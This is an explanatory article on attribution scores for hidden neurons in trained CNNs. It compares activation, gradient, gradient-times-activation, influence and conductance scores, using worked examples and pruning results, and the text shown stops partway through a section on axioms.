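# Attribution Scores for Hidden Neurons in Trained CNNs: What They Measure and What They Leave Out

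## Hidden units and the choices behind every score

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network used mainly on images. It takes in the pixels of an image and usually outputs one number for each class it has learned to distinguish, such as "beagle" or "sports car". To get from the pixels to those numbers, it computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units. An attribution score for a hidden unit is a number meant to express how much the unit had to do with an output.

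Researchers have proposed many such scores, which can disagree about the same unit. Some of the disagreement comes from the methods, but much of it comes from choices made before the method is run. Two people can apply the same method to the same network and get different scores if they explain different outputs, group the units differently, or use different baselines.

*Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture in Stanford's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), says CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a different architecture, have taken over since 2021. The networks that recur in the literature on unit scores, such as VGG16 and Inception, come from the CNN period.

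### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a block of numbers, for instance 32 pixels wide, 32 high and three colour values deep. A filter is a much smaller block of weights, say 5 by 5 by 3, learned in training. The network multiplies each of the 75 numbers in one patch of the image by the corresponding weight in the filter, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias, to get a single value. It then moves the filter along one pixel and repeats the calculation. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a 32-by-32 image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so each filter produces a 28-by-28 grid of values, called a feature map, and six filters produce six maps.

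The network then applies the ReLU, a function that turns every negative value into zero and leaves the rest alone. A second convolutional layer treats the stack of six maps like an image with six colours, so its filters are six values deep. Later convolutional layers work the same way. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, often to half their width and height. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and blotches of colour. Filters in higher layers may respond to honeycomb or wheel patterns, according to Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*.

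The last layer usually has a connection from every value in the layer before it to every class. Its outputs are the logits, one raw score per class, which can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns n logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

### Neurons and channels

A neuron is one hidden value at one position of a feature map, and a channel is the whole map. The first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons but only 96 channels, according to Stanford CS231n. All 3,025 neurons in a channel share the same 363 weights and the same bias, so they differ only in which patch of the image they cover. Papers use these terms loosely. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), for example, scores a channel when it reports that "filter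 76" in a layer of Inception highlights red regions.

One way to score a channel is to add up the scores of its neurons, but positive and negative scores can then cancel. Suppose a channel responds to wheels, and a photograph shows two, one on a sports car and one on a lorry behind it. Later layers can weigh the two positions with opposite signs. If the neuron at the first wheel scores +5 for "sports car" and the neuron at the second scores −5, the channel's total is 0, the same as for a channel that didn't respond to the picture. Adding the absolute values gives 10, which shows that the channel had an effect but not in which direction. Scores can cancel this way even after a ReLU, when the activations themselves are never negative, because the weights leading out of a unit may be negative.

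### Choosing the output

The quantity of interest is the output that a score explains, and changing it can change which units score highest. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) looked for the most influential units in one intermediate layer of VGG16, using a photograph that the network labels "sports car". With the probability of "sports car" as the quantity of interest, the top two units traced back to a wheel and the side of the car. When they switched to the probability of "sports car" minus the probability of "convertible", the top unit traced back to the hard top. Convertibles have wheels too, so wheels do little to separate the two classes. The photograph, the network, the layer and the measure of influence (an averaged gradient) all stayed the same. The example illustrates the effect but does not measure it, since it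 rests on a handful of car pictures and on a person recognising a roof in them.

If a unit raises the "sports car" and "convertible" logits by 2 each, it contributes 2 to the "sports car" logit and 0 to the difference between the two logits.

How much of a score remains after the subtraction depends on the alternative class. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) explains differences between two logits in a ResNet50, another CNN. It scores "concepts", which are directions across many units, but the same point applies to single units. When beagle was compared with English foxhound, a breed the model often confuses with it, several concepts raised both logits, so their contributions partly cancelled. More of the evidence for beagle remained when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback. One concept from the set that describes beagles counted strongly in favour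 of the foxhound, which an ordinary importance score for "beagle" would not show.

The survey *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives an example in which the same part of an image can count for or against a class, depending on the quantity being explained. The class is "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, and the image also contains a locomotive. Both objects contribute to the raw class score. If the quantity explained is instead a log-likelihood ratio, which compares the class with the others, the locomotive counts against "passenger car" because it is evidence for "locomotive".

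### Logits, probabilities and the push that changes nothing

Even when a score concerns a single class, with no rival class named, it can be computed from that class's logit or its probability. The choice matters for scores because adding the same amount t to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives the short proof. Each exponential in the softmax formula becomes exp(zᵢ + t) = exp(t) · exp(zᵢ), so the factor exp(t) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities.

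So a hidden unit that raises every logit by 10 can have a very large score for any single logit but no effect on the network's predictions. Training does not remove such shifts, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that there is therefore no training pressure towards any systematic link between image features and a shift common to all logits. The amount t can also vary from image to image, as long as it is the same for all classes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to show that adding the same function to all logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss.

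A difference of two logits avoids the problem because t cancels in the subtraction. A probability avoids it too. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), a re-implementation of an earlier method, favours explaining the softmax output because this brings the rival classes into the explanation. But probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which can hide a unit's effect. With two classes, a unit that increases the lead between the logits from 10 to 11 raises the leader's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.99998.

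There is no standard output against which to score hidden units. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the logit of the top class, Leino and colleagues use softmax outputs, and Visser and colleagues use a difference of logits. The sizes of the scores therefore can't be meaningfully compared across these papers.

### One image or many

A local score describes a unit's part in the output for one image. A global score describes its part over a set of images, which someone also has to choose. Leino and colleagues call this set the distribution of interest and give as examples a single image, all images of cats, and all images in a dataset. A single image is used to explain one decision, images of cats to find what the network generally relies on for that class, and the full dataset to find units that matter across the whole dataset.

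People usually average local scores to get a global one, which lets positive and negative scores cancel again. If a unit scores +4 on half the images and −4 on the other half, the mean of its signed scores is 0, while the mean of their absolute values is 4. Visser and colleagues define both means. Reporting both seems safest, as either alone can mislead.

Some software documentation also uses "global" for methods that multiply their gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, and "local" for methods that leave that step out. This distinction is unrelated to the number of images.

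### What to count from

A unit's contribution is measured relative to a baseline input. For image networks, the baseline is often an all-black image, for which, according to Dhamdhere and colleagues, the network's score for the class in question is close to zero. The contributions then have to account for the difference between that score and the score on the real image.

The same baseline values can represent different images, depending on how pixels are encoded, and this can change attribution scores. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs on handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same pictures with every value lowered by 1, so they run from −1 to 0. The paper tests integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the image. With a baseline of all zeros,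 the method scored the pixels differently in the two networks, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The difference disappeared when the baseline was a black picture for both networks. The experiment scored pixels, but scores for hidden units that start from an input baseline depend on that baseline in the same way.

A black image also does not necessarily set the hidden units to zero, because the biases still apply. Some methods therefore set the baseline directly in the hidden layer, as Visser and colleagues do by starting from a state with every concept at zero. Removing a unit raises the similar problem of which value to put in its place. A plain gradient on one image needs no baseline, since it compares the image only with nearly identical ones.

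### Two meanings of "neuron attribution"

In software libraries, "neuron attribution" can mean either dividing the credit for an output among hidden units or dividing the credit for one hidden unit's activation among the pixels of the input image.

Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch networks, has separate names for two kinds of attribution. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced the library in *Captum* (2020). In Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, "layer attribution" is the contribution of each neuron in a layer to the model's output, and "neuron attribution" is the contribution of each input feature to the activation of one hidden neuron. Someone who wants to know how important a neuron is to the output therefore needs the layer methods. The official PyTorch tutorial describes neuron attribution as the analogue of layer attribution for a single neuron, which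 could lead a reader to expect a single number instead of one for each input feature.

Layer methods and neuron methods return results of different shapes. The example in Captum's *Neuron Attribution* uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and a first layer with 12 channels of 32 by 32 neurons. For one image, a layer method returns 12,288 numbers, one per neuron. A neuron method applied to the neuron at index (4, 1, 2) returns 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Most of the neuron methods also let a user select a range of neurons, such as a whole channel, and the library then computes one set of scores for the sum of their activations.

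Conductance, a score that measures how the output changes through a hidden unit as the image moves away from the baseline, can have either meaning. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the name both for the part of a single pixel's contribution that flows through the neuron to the output and for the total of those parts over all pixels. Captum provides the per-pixel values under its neuron methods and, as its *Layer Attribution* explains, the total under its layer methods.

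### Five questions about a unit

"Does this unit matter?" can stand for at least five questions, and the answers need not agree.

1. Is the unit active? Its activation on the image settles this, and no output comes into it.
2. Would a small change to it matter? This is sensitivity, the rate at which the output moves when the activation moves slightly.
3. How much of the output does a method credit to it? This is contribution, and it requires a rule for dividing the output among the units, usually together with a baseline.
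4. What happens without it? One fixes the activation at some other value, runs the rest of the network again and compares.
5. What does it detect? For this one has to look at the unit's activations on many images, and a complete answer may still contain nothing about any class score.

A unit can be strongly active and still have no effect on the output if all its outgoing weights are zero. Two units can duplicate each other so well that the network still works if either is removed, but not if both are. A unit can reliably detect dog ears in a network that never uses dog ears to tell its classes apart. Leino and colleagues explicitly distinguish sensitivity from contribution, calling them "influence" and "attribution", and suspect that the two have complementary uses.

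### A network small enough to check by hand

Three hidden units are enough to make the scores come apart. Call their activations a, b and c, and suppose that on some image a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2. The output, which one can think of as a logit, is

F = 3·min(a + b, 1) − 0.5c

The term min(a + b, 1) is the smaller of a + b and 1, so a and b contribute to a shared signal that stops growing once their sum reaches 1. A real network can implement this cap with a ReLU, since min(s, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Unit c lowers the output. On this image, a + b is 4, well above the cap, so F = 3·1 − 0.5·2 = 2.

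At the baseline, all three units and the output are 0, so there is a difference of 2 to explain. The activations grow in proportion between the baseline and the image, as they would if each were a fixed multiple of the image's brightness. A tenth of the way along, a, b and c are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The output does not grow in proportion. It rises to 2.75 a quarter of the way along, where a + b reaches 1, and after that only c changes it, lowering it to 2.

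## Activity and sensitivity: activation and gradient scores

The cheapest score for a hidden unit is its activation, because the network has already computed it on the way to the output. Write hⱼ for the activation of unit j. Then

activation score = hⱼ

In the three-unit network, a, b and c score 1, 3 and 2, so b ranks first. A channel's score is usually the mean over its activation map. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) considered the mean, the standard deviation and the share of positions where the map is above zero as ways to find channels they could delete. They reasoned that a filter works as a detector, and one that hardly responds probably contributes little to the task.

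A unit gets the same activation score whether the class being explained is "beagle" or "sports car". The score also doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the class score. As Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, a ReLU unit's activation is never negative, but its effect on a class score can be positive or negative. Unit c scores 2, twice as much as unit a, even though c is the unit that lowers the output.

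This happens in real networks too. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared activations with contributions in ResNet-50 and note that a highly active unit can inhibit the output. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. Activations can show that a unit responded to an image, or responded more to one image than to another, but not whether its contributions were positive or negative.

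### The gradient

The gradient score brings in the output:

gradient score = ∂F/∂hⱼ

This is the unit's sensitivity, with the other units in the layer held fixed. In the small network, a + b is 4, far above the cap of 1. Raising a from 1 to 1.01 leaves min(a + b, 1) at 1, so the gradient for a is 0, and the same is true for b. Raising c by 0.01 lowers F by 0.005, so its gradient is −0.5. This score ranks c first by magnitude, and the negative sign correctly shows that increasing c lowers the output.

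A gradient score does not depend directly on how active the unit is. A unit with an activation of zero can have a large gradient, because a small change in its activation would change the output a lot, so a ranking by gradient may put inactive units at the top. That ranking is fine for someone planning to adjust units, but misleading for someone who wants to know what produced the output on a particular image.

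The best-known gradient score for channels comes from Grad-CAM, a method for drawing heat maps over an image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give channel k the weight

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where y is the logit of the chosen class, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and the sum runs over all Z positions in the map. The weight is the gradient averaged over space. To draw the heat map, Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. With the signs of the gradients reversed, the same recipe highlights regions that count against the class.

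Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network, meaning that it treats the later layers as a weighted sum. This is exact in CNNs that average each final map into one number and feed those numbers straight into the class scores. In these networks, the gradient is the same at every position in a map, and αₖ is the classifier's weight for the channel, up to a constant factor. In other networks, the gradient varies across the map, and positive and negative values can cancel when averaged. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes the weights as indicating which features matter to a class "throughout the image overall". If the wheel channel from the earlier example has gradients of +1 and −1 at its two wheels and 0 elsewhere, its weight is 0 and both wheels are missing from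 the heat map.

### The rescaling test

Activation and gradient scores share a more basic defect, which we can show without any data. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number k, its activation becomes k times as large on every image, because ReLU(kx) = k · ReLU(x). If we then divide the unit's outgoing weights by k, the next layer receives the same input as before, so the network computes the same function. For a channel, we rescale the whole filter in this way.

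*Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this operation exactly and calls it neuron-wise rescaling. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had already used symmetries of ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to build equivalent models with arbitrarily sharper loss surfaces. They argued from this that sharpness alone can't explain why a network does well on new data.

Rescaling unit c with k = 10 changes its activation from 2 to 20 and its gradient from −0.5 to −0.05. With k = 0.1, they would be 0.2 and −5. So c can be the most or least active unit in the layer, in networks that give the same output for every image. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling units separately can also arbitrarily reorder a ranking by activation variance, another common basis for pruning.

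Comparing the raw activations of two units is therefore a bit like comparing a length in metres with one in feet. Comparing one unit's activations on two images is safe, because k is the same for both. A ranking of units by activation or gradient is not a property of the function that the network computes, but it can still be useful in a particular trained network if training has left the units on similar scales.

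The product of the two scores passes the test because the rescaling factor k cancels. For c, the product is 2 × (−0.5) = −1 before the rescaling and 20 × (−0.05) = −1 after it.

### Gradient times activation

The product also has a meaning of its own. Suppose one sets unit j to zero and asks how much the output changes. Hold the other units in the layer fixed and treat F as a function of hⱼ alone. The first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the function along its tangent at the current value, gives

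F(0) ≈ F(hⱼ) − hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ

and so

F(hⱼ) − F(0) ≈ hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ

The left side is the output with the unit minus the output without it. The right side is gradient times activation, which is positive if the unit raises the output and negative if it lowers it. For c, the estimate is −1. The exact answer is also −1, because F is 2 with c and 3 without it. For a and b, the estimate is 0.

The approximation leaves out a remainder, which for a smooth function is ½ · F″(ξ) · hⱼ², where F″ is the second derivative and ξ is some value between 0 and hⱼ. Molchanov and colleagues drop it, mainly because calculating it takes a lot of computation, but also because ReLUs tend to keep it small. When F is a logit in a ReLU network, it is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature between the joins where the pieces meet. All of the error comes from joins between the unit's current activation and zero, but even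 one can make the estimate worthless.

The product saves computing time. VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, so measuring the effect of removing each one takes 4,224 runs over the data, while a single backward pass supplies the gradients for all of them. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, derive the same formula and use it for the same reason in language models with millions of neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the score "gradient\*activation", Melander and colleagues call it "ActGrad", and researchers who work on pruning usually call it "the Taylor criterion".

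### What pruning adds to the evidence

Molchanov and colleagues apply the formula to the training loss C instead of a class score. For a channel with M positions, they use

channel score = | (1/M) · Σ hₘ · ∂C/∂hₘ |

For each image, the method sums the products over positions and takes the absolute value, then averages the results over images. Products can therefore cancel between positions but not between images. The method drops the sign because the gradient of the loss averages out to nearly zero late in training, so signed averages would carry almost no information about any channel. Without the sign, a high score doesn't show whether the channel helps or hurts.

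The sign of a channel's effect on the loss was a poor guide to pruning, even when the researchers measured it exactly. They removed each channel of a VGG16 one at a time, recorded the change in loss, and used these measurements to choose which channels to prune. Accuracy stayed higher when they pruned the channels with the smallest absolute effect than when they used the signed effect, which favours pruning channels whose individual removal lowers the loss. Such channels may be balancing others.

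On a VGG16 adapted to recognise 200 bird species, pruning with the Taylor criterion kept accuracy higher than pruning by mean activation or weight size at nearly every level of pruning. On ImageNet, a VGG16 pruned to 52% of its channels needed about a quarter of the original arithmetic, and its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scoring) fell from 89.3% to 84.5%.

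These are good results for pruning, but they are weaker evidence for the score because the procedure retrains the network briefly after each deletion, and retraining can repair a bad choice. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned AlexNet, an older CNN, on ImageNet, the Taylor criterion beat random deletion by only 0 to 4% at an equal amount of arithmetic. The raw scores also ranked channels in the first layers too high, so the method divides each score by the combined size of the scores in its layer. Comparing channels across layers therefore depends on a correction that doesn't follow from the Taylor derivation.

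The criterion is still in use. *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning* (2025) lists it among its methods, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) credits it with inspiring many later methods. It has also spread to language models, where Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) rank neurons by the absolute value of the product in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. As a check, they ranked neurons on arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 included 61% to 93% of the neurons that earlier work had tied to arithmetic by a different method.

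The product of activation and gradient doesn't always give the best ranking. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compared scores for choosing which channels to keep in a language model built from many specialised sub-networks. On a test of school mathematics problems, the model pruned by activation scored 58.2, the one pruned by gradient 51.7, and the one pruned by their product 46.3. This is only one kind of model and one way of pruning, but it is a reason not to treat the Taylor argument as a guarantee of the best ranking.

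### Saturation

Gradient times activation gives both a and b a score of 0, yet together they supply the entire positive part of the output. If a and b were both zero, F would be −1 instead of 2.

The cause is saturation. The output depends on the shared signal, but small changes to that signal around the actual image don't change the output. A gradient measures only the effect of such small changes, so it is zero, and multiplying it by the activation still gives zero.

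Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate saturation with a single unit. The input is 1, the unit doubles it to 2, and the output equals the unit's value but is capped at 1. The gradient is 0 and so is the product of activation and gradient, although setting the unit to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Taylor estimate is wrong here because the output levels off between the unit's current value and zero.

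In the three-unit network, by contrast, the estimate is exact for each unit on its own. Without a, unit b still fills the cap, and without b, unit a just fills it. The mistake is to add the separate estimates and conclude that the pair doesn't matter. Some later methods replace the gradient with the average slope between the unit's current activation and zero. Ablation-CAM weights channels this way for its heat maps, according to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026). This slope would correct the single-unit case, where it is 0.5, but it would still be 0 for a and for b.

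Larger models show the same weakness. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers on small algorithmic tasks and examined early-layer components that ranked highly by gradient but seemed dispensable when removed one at a time. Removing them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual removals had predicted. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) reports a milder version in models of atoms and molecules, where the summed first-order estimates became less accurate as pruning removed more of the model but stayed strongly correlated with the real changes.

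Activation times gradient can also be too large when the function has a kink. Suppose a unit with activation h affects the output only through max(h − 1, 0), and h is 1.1. The output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the product is 1.1, eleven times the true effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a similar example but place the unit just below the threshold, where the gradient is 0. Their argument works if the unit is just above the threshold instead.

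The product of activation and gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the output is −h + 2 · max(h − 1, 0), where h is the unit's activation. On an image where h is 1.2, the output is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8. Removing the unit would raise the output to 0, so the unit lowers it by 0.8. But the slope at 1.2 is +1, so the product is +1.2, and a person reading that score would conclude that the unit supports the class.

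### Internal influence

If the gradient at one image is unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to average it over several. Leino and colleagues split the network into two functions, h from the pixels to a hidden layer and g from that layer to the quantity of interest. They define the influence of unit j as

influence = ∫ ∂g/∂zⱼ · P(x) dx

where zⱼ is the unit's activation, P is the distribution of interest, and the derivative is taken at h(x), the layer's activations on image x. In practice this is the mean gradient over a set of images.

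The choice of P can change the scores substantially. If P is a single image, influence is the ordinary gradient, and the scores for a, b and c in the small network are again 0, 0 and −0.5. If P is spread evenly along the straight path from the baseline to the image, the gradient for a and b is 3 for the first quarter of the path, until a + b reaches 1, and 0 after that, so each averages 0.75. The gradient for c is −0.5 along the whole path.

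| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Influence along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| c | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| c, rescaled with k = 10 | 20 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |

Averaging along the path restores nonzero scores for a and b, but influence is still not a share of the output. Unit b scores no higher than a, though it is three times as active, and the three influences add up to 1, while the output is 2. Influence also fails the rescaling test, as the last row shows, because it is still a gradient.

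Leino and colleagues defend their measure with a uniqueness proof. They show that the average gradient is the only measure of an input's influence that meets three conditions: it returns the coefficients when the model is linear, it depends only on how the model behaves on the distribution of interest, and it weights parts of that distribution in proportion to their probability. Two further conditions extend the result to hidden units. The proof is sound, but the first condition excludes some alternatives from the start. For an output of 3h, the score must be 3 whatever the value of h, which rules out gradient times activation. So the theorem is useful to someone who has already decided to measure sensitivity, but it isn't a reason to measure it.

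Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a unit's value falls from 0 to −1 between baseline and image, and the output falls with it. The gradient is +1 throughout, so the influence is +1 even though the output fell. A ReLU unit can't go negative, but the same problem arises if it is active on a black baseline image and inactive on the real one. Leino and colleagues answer that the objection assumes completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output, and they see no reason to demand this of a measure of sensitivity. The +1 correctly predicts that increasing the unit's value would raise the output, but it is wrong about the unit's effect on this output, which was to lower it. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues propose instead, also takes into account how far and in which direction the unit's value changed.

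### One-class experts in VGG16

The best evidence that influence is useful in practice comes from an experiment in which Leino and colleagues tried to extract a single class from VGG16. They used the first fully connected layer, which comes after the convolutions. Each of its 4,096 units outputs a single value with no spatial position.

For a given class, they averaged the gradient of that class's softmax output over images of the class. They kept the units with the most positive or most negative influence and set the others to zero. They then ran the rest of the network as usual and read its output as "this class" or "not this class". They call the resulting classifier an expert if it has better recall than the full model and comparable or better precision. Recall is the share of the class's images that a classifier identifies, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are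 right. For comparison, they built classifiers from the units with the highest average activation.

| Class | Recall, full model | Recall, units chosen by influence | Recall, units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case, which matters because a classifier that labeled everything "chainsaw" would also have perfect recall. The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the layer, and as little as 1% of the units could match the full model. Sets chosen by activation needed at least half the units to match it, and the very small ones had a recall of zero.

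A related test suggests that the influential units matter for the class as a whole, not just for single images. Leino and colleagues switched off units in order of influence and measured how far the class output fell. Ranking the units by their average influence over the class worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each image.

The recall figures are probably inflated. The researchers chose the numbers of positive and negative units by a parameter sweep, keeping the combination with the best recall, and the paper does not mention a separate set of images for the sweep. They also tested only five classes. Some of the improvement may come from silencing most of a layer rather than from finding the right units, because silencing removes evidence for rival classes and makes the remaining class easier to predict. But this should also help the activation-based sets, and influence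 still beat them on all five classes, by .08 for park bench and .50 for chainsaw. Leino and colleagues did not try gradient times activation, so its recall on these classes is unknown.

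## Contribution: dividing an output among units

Gradient times activation gives units a, b and c in the small network scores of 0, 0 and −1. These add up to −1, but the output rises by 2 between the baseline and the image. Completeness forbids such a mismatch. For a layer with n units, it requires contributions C₁ to Cₙ that satisfy

C₁ + … + Cₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

where x is the image and x′ is the baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that other authors call the property "summation to delta" and that game theorists call it "efficiency".

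The requirement applies to one layer at a time. The scores in each layer add up to the same total, so adding scores from two layers counts the output twice, and a unit in a layer of 50 will usually have a larger share than one in a layer of 5,000. The requirement also assumes that everything the output depends on passes through the layer. In a ResNet, some connections skip layers, and the units in a skipped layer can account only for the part of the change that passed through them.

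Completeness alone barely constrains the scores, because it is a single equation with many unknowns. In the small network, scores of 2, 0 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 100, −99 and 1. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) warn in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that a decomposition with this property is not unique and not guaranteed to be meaningful. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the small network, a and b together add 3 and c subtracts 1, so this rule would give the pair 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 and give c 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. These scores add up to the output, but c's score counts in favour of the class even though c lowers the output.

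### Integrated Gradients

The best-known complete method comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They call it Integrated Gradients and define it for pixels. Imagine the image changing gradually from the baseline to its final state, with α running from 0 to 1 along the way. At each moment, a pixel's small change multiplied by the gradient for that pixel is its part of the output's small change. Adding up these parts gives the pixel's score:

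IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

The gradient is evaluated at the intermediate image x′ + α(x − x′), and the integral is over α from 0 to 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes in the output add up to the total change.

Averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline keeps saturation from reducing the score to zero. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the input is 2 and the output is capped at 1, so the gradient at the input is 0. Along the path from a baseline of 0, the gradient averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output.

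In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 intermediate images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total, and using more images if they don't.

### Conductance

To get from pixels to hidden units, Dhamdhere and colleagues apply the chain rule. A pixel can affect the output only through the units hⱼ of the hidden layer, so

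∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Substituting this into the formula for IGᵢ splits each pixel's score into one part per unit. One can picture the parts as a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each unit. Each row adds up to the pixel's Integrated Gradients score. Each column adds up to the unit's conductance:

conductance of unit j = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

Conductance is therefore complete, because the entries of a table have the same sum whether one adds them by rows or by columns.

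Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, use the same table to score units for one region of an image by adding up only the rows for that region's pixels. On a photograph of two traffic lights, they scored the units in one convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 for the light on the right and set the top 1% to zero. The recomputed pixel scores moved to the light on the left, and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they removed the top 1% by ordinary conductance instead, the pixel scores scattered over the image and confidence fell to 0.939. The scattered scores suggest that ordinary conductance had picked units that contributed to the image as a whole, though this is only one photograph.

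The formula looks expensive, since it needs the gradient of every unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their own implementation scaled poorly, and Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed how to avoid the problem. Their proof takes three steps. On a straight path, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is simply the rate dxᵢ/dα at which the pixel changes. This lets one move the sum over pixels inside the integral, where it becomes Σᵢ ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα. By the chain rule, that sum is the rate dhⱼ/dα at which the unit's activation changes, and so

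conductance of unit j = ∫ ∂F/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα dα

The pixels have disappeared from the formula. As the image changes, the activations of the layer trace out a path of their own, and conductance adds up gradient times change in activation along it. Shrikumar and colleagues call this version Neuron Integrated Gradients and compute it as a sum over n steps:

Σₖ (gradient for hⱼ at step k) × (hⱼ at step k − hⱼ at step k − 1)

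In the small network, a, b and c grow steadily to 1, 3 and 2. Each unit's conductance is therefore its influence along the path times its change in activation: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for a, 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for b and −0.5 × 2 = −1 for c. The total is 2. The step-by-step sum approximates these values. With 10 steps, it gives 0.6, 1.8 and −1 (total 1.4), and with 50 steps it gives 0.72, 2.16 and −1 (total 1.88). Completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic, because the shortfall shows that the steps are too coarse.

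Conductance also passes the rescaling test, because multiplying a unit's activation by k multiplies its changes by k and divides its gradient by k.

Dhamdhere and colleagues support conductance with the toy cases of saturation and overshooting mentioned earlier. They place the unit on the wrong side of the threshold in the overshooting case, and they write the saturating output as max(y, 1), which must be a misprint for min(y, 1). With both errors corrected, conductance equals the change in the output in each case.

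Even when corrected, the toy cases give no reason to prefer conductance over other complete methods, because each has only one unit in the layer, so completeness alone determines the score.

### What the axioms establish

In their 2018 preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues say they have no result singling out conductance as the best definition. The 2019 ICLR version adds a partial result. It writes the network as F(x) = g(h(x)), where h computes the hidden layer and g computes the output from that layer, and states four axioms.

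1. Linearity: if g is a weighted sum of two functions, the scores for g are the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.
2. Insensitivity: a unit that never affects g scores 0.
3. Completeness.
4. Partition consistency: suppose pixels and units fall into matching groups, so that each unit depends only on the pixels in its own group. Then each group of units has the same total score as its group of pixels.

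According to the first theorem, any method that satisfies linearity, insensitivity and completeness must be a path method or an average of several path methods. A path method follows the activations along some route from their baseline values to their actual values and adds up the gradient times the change in activation at each step, as conductance does. The proof covers only bounded, discrete domains.

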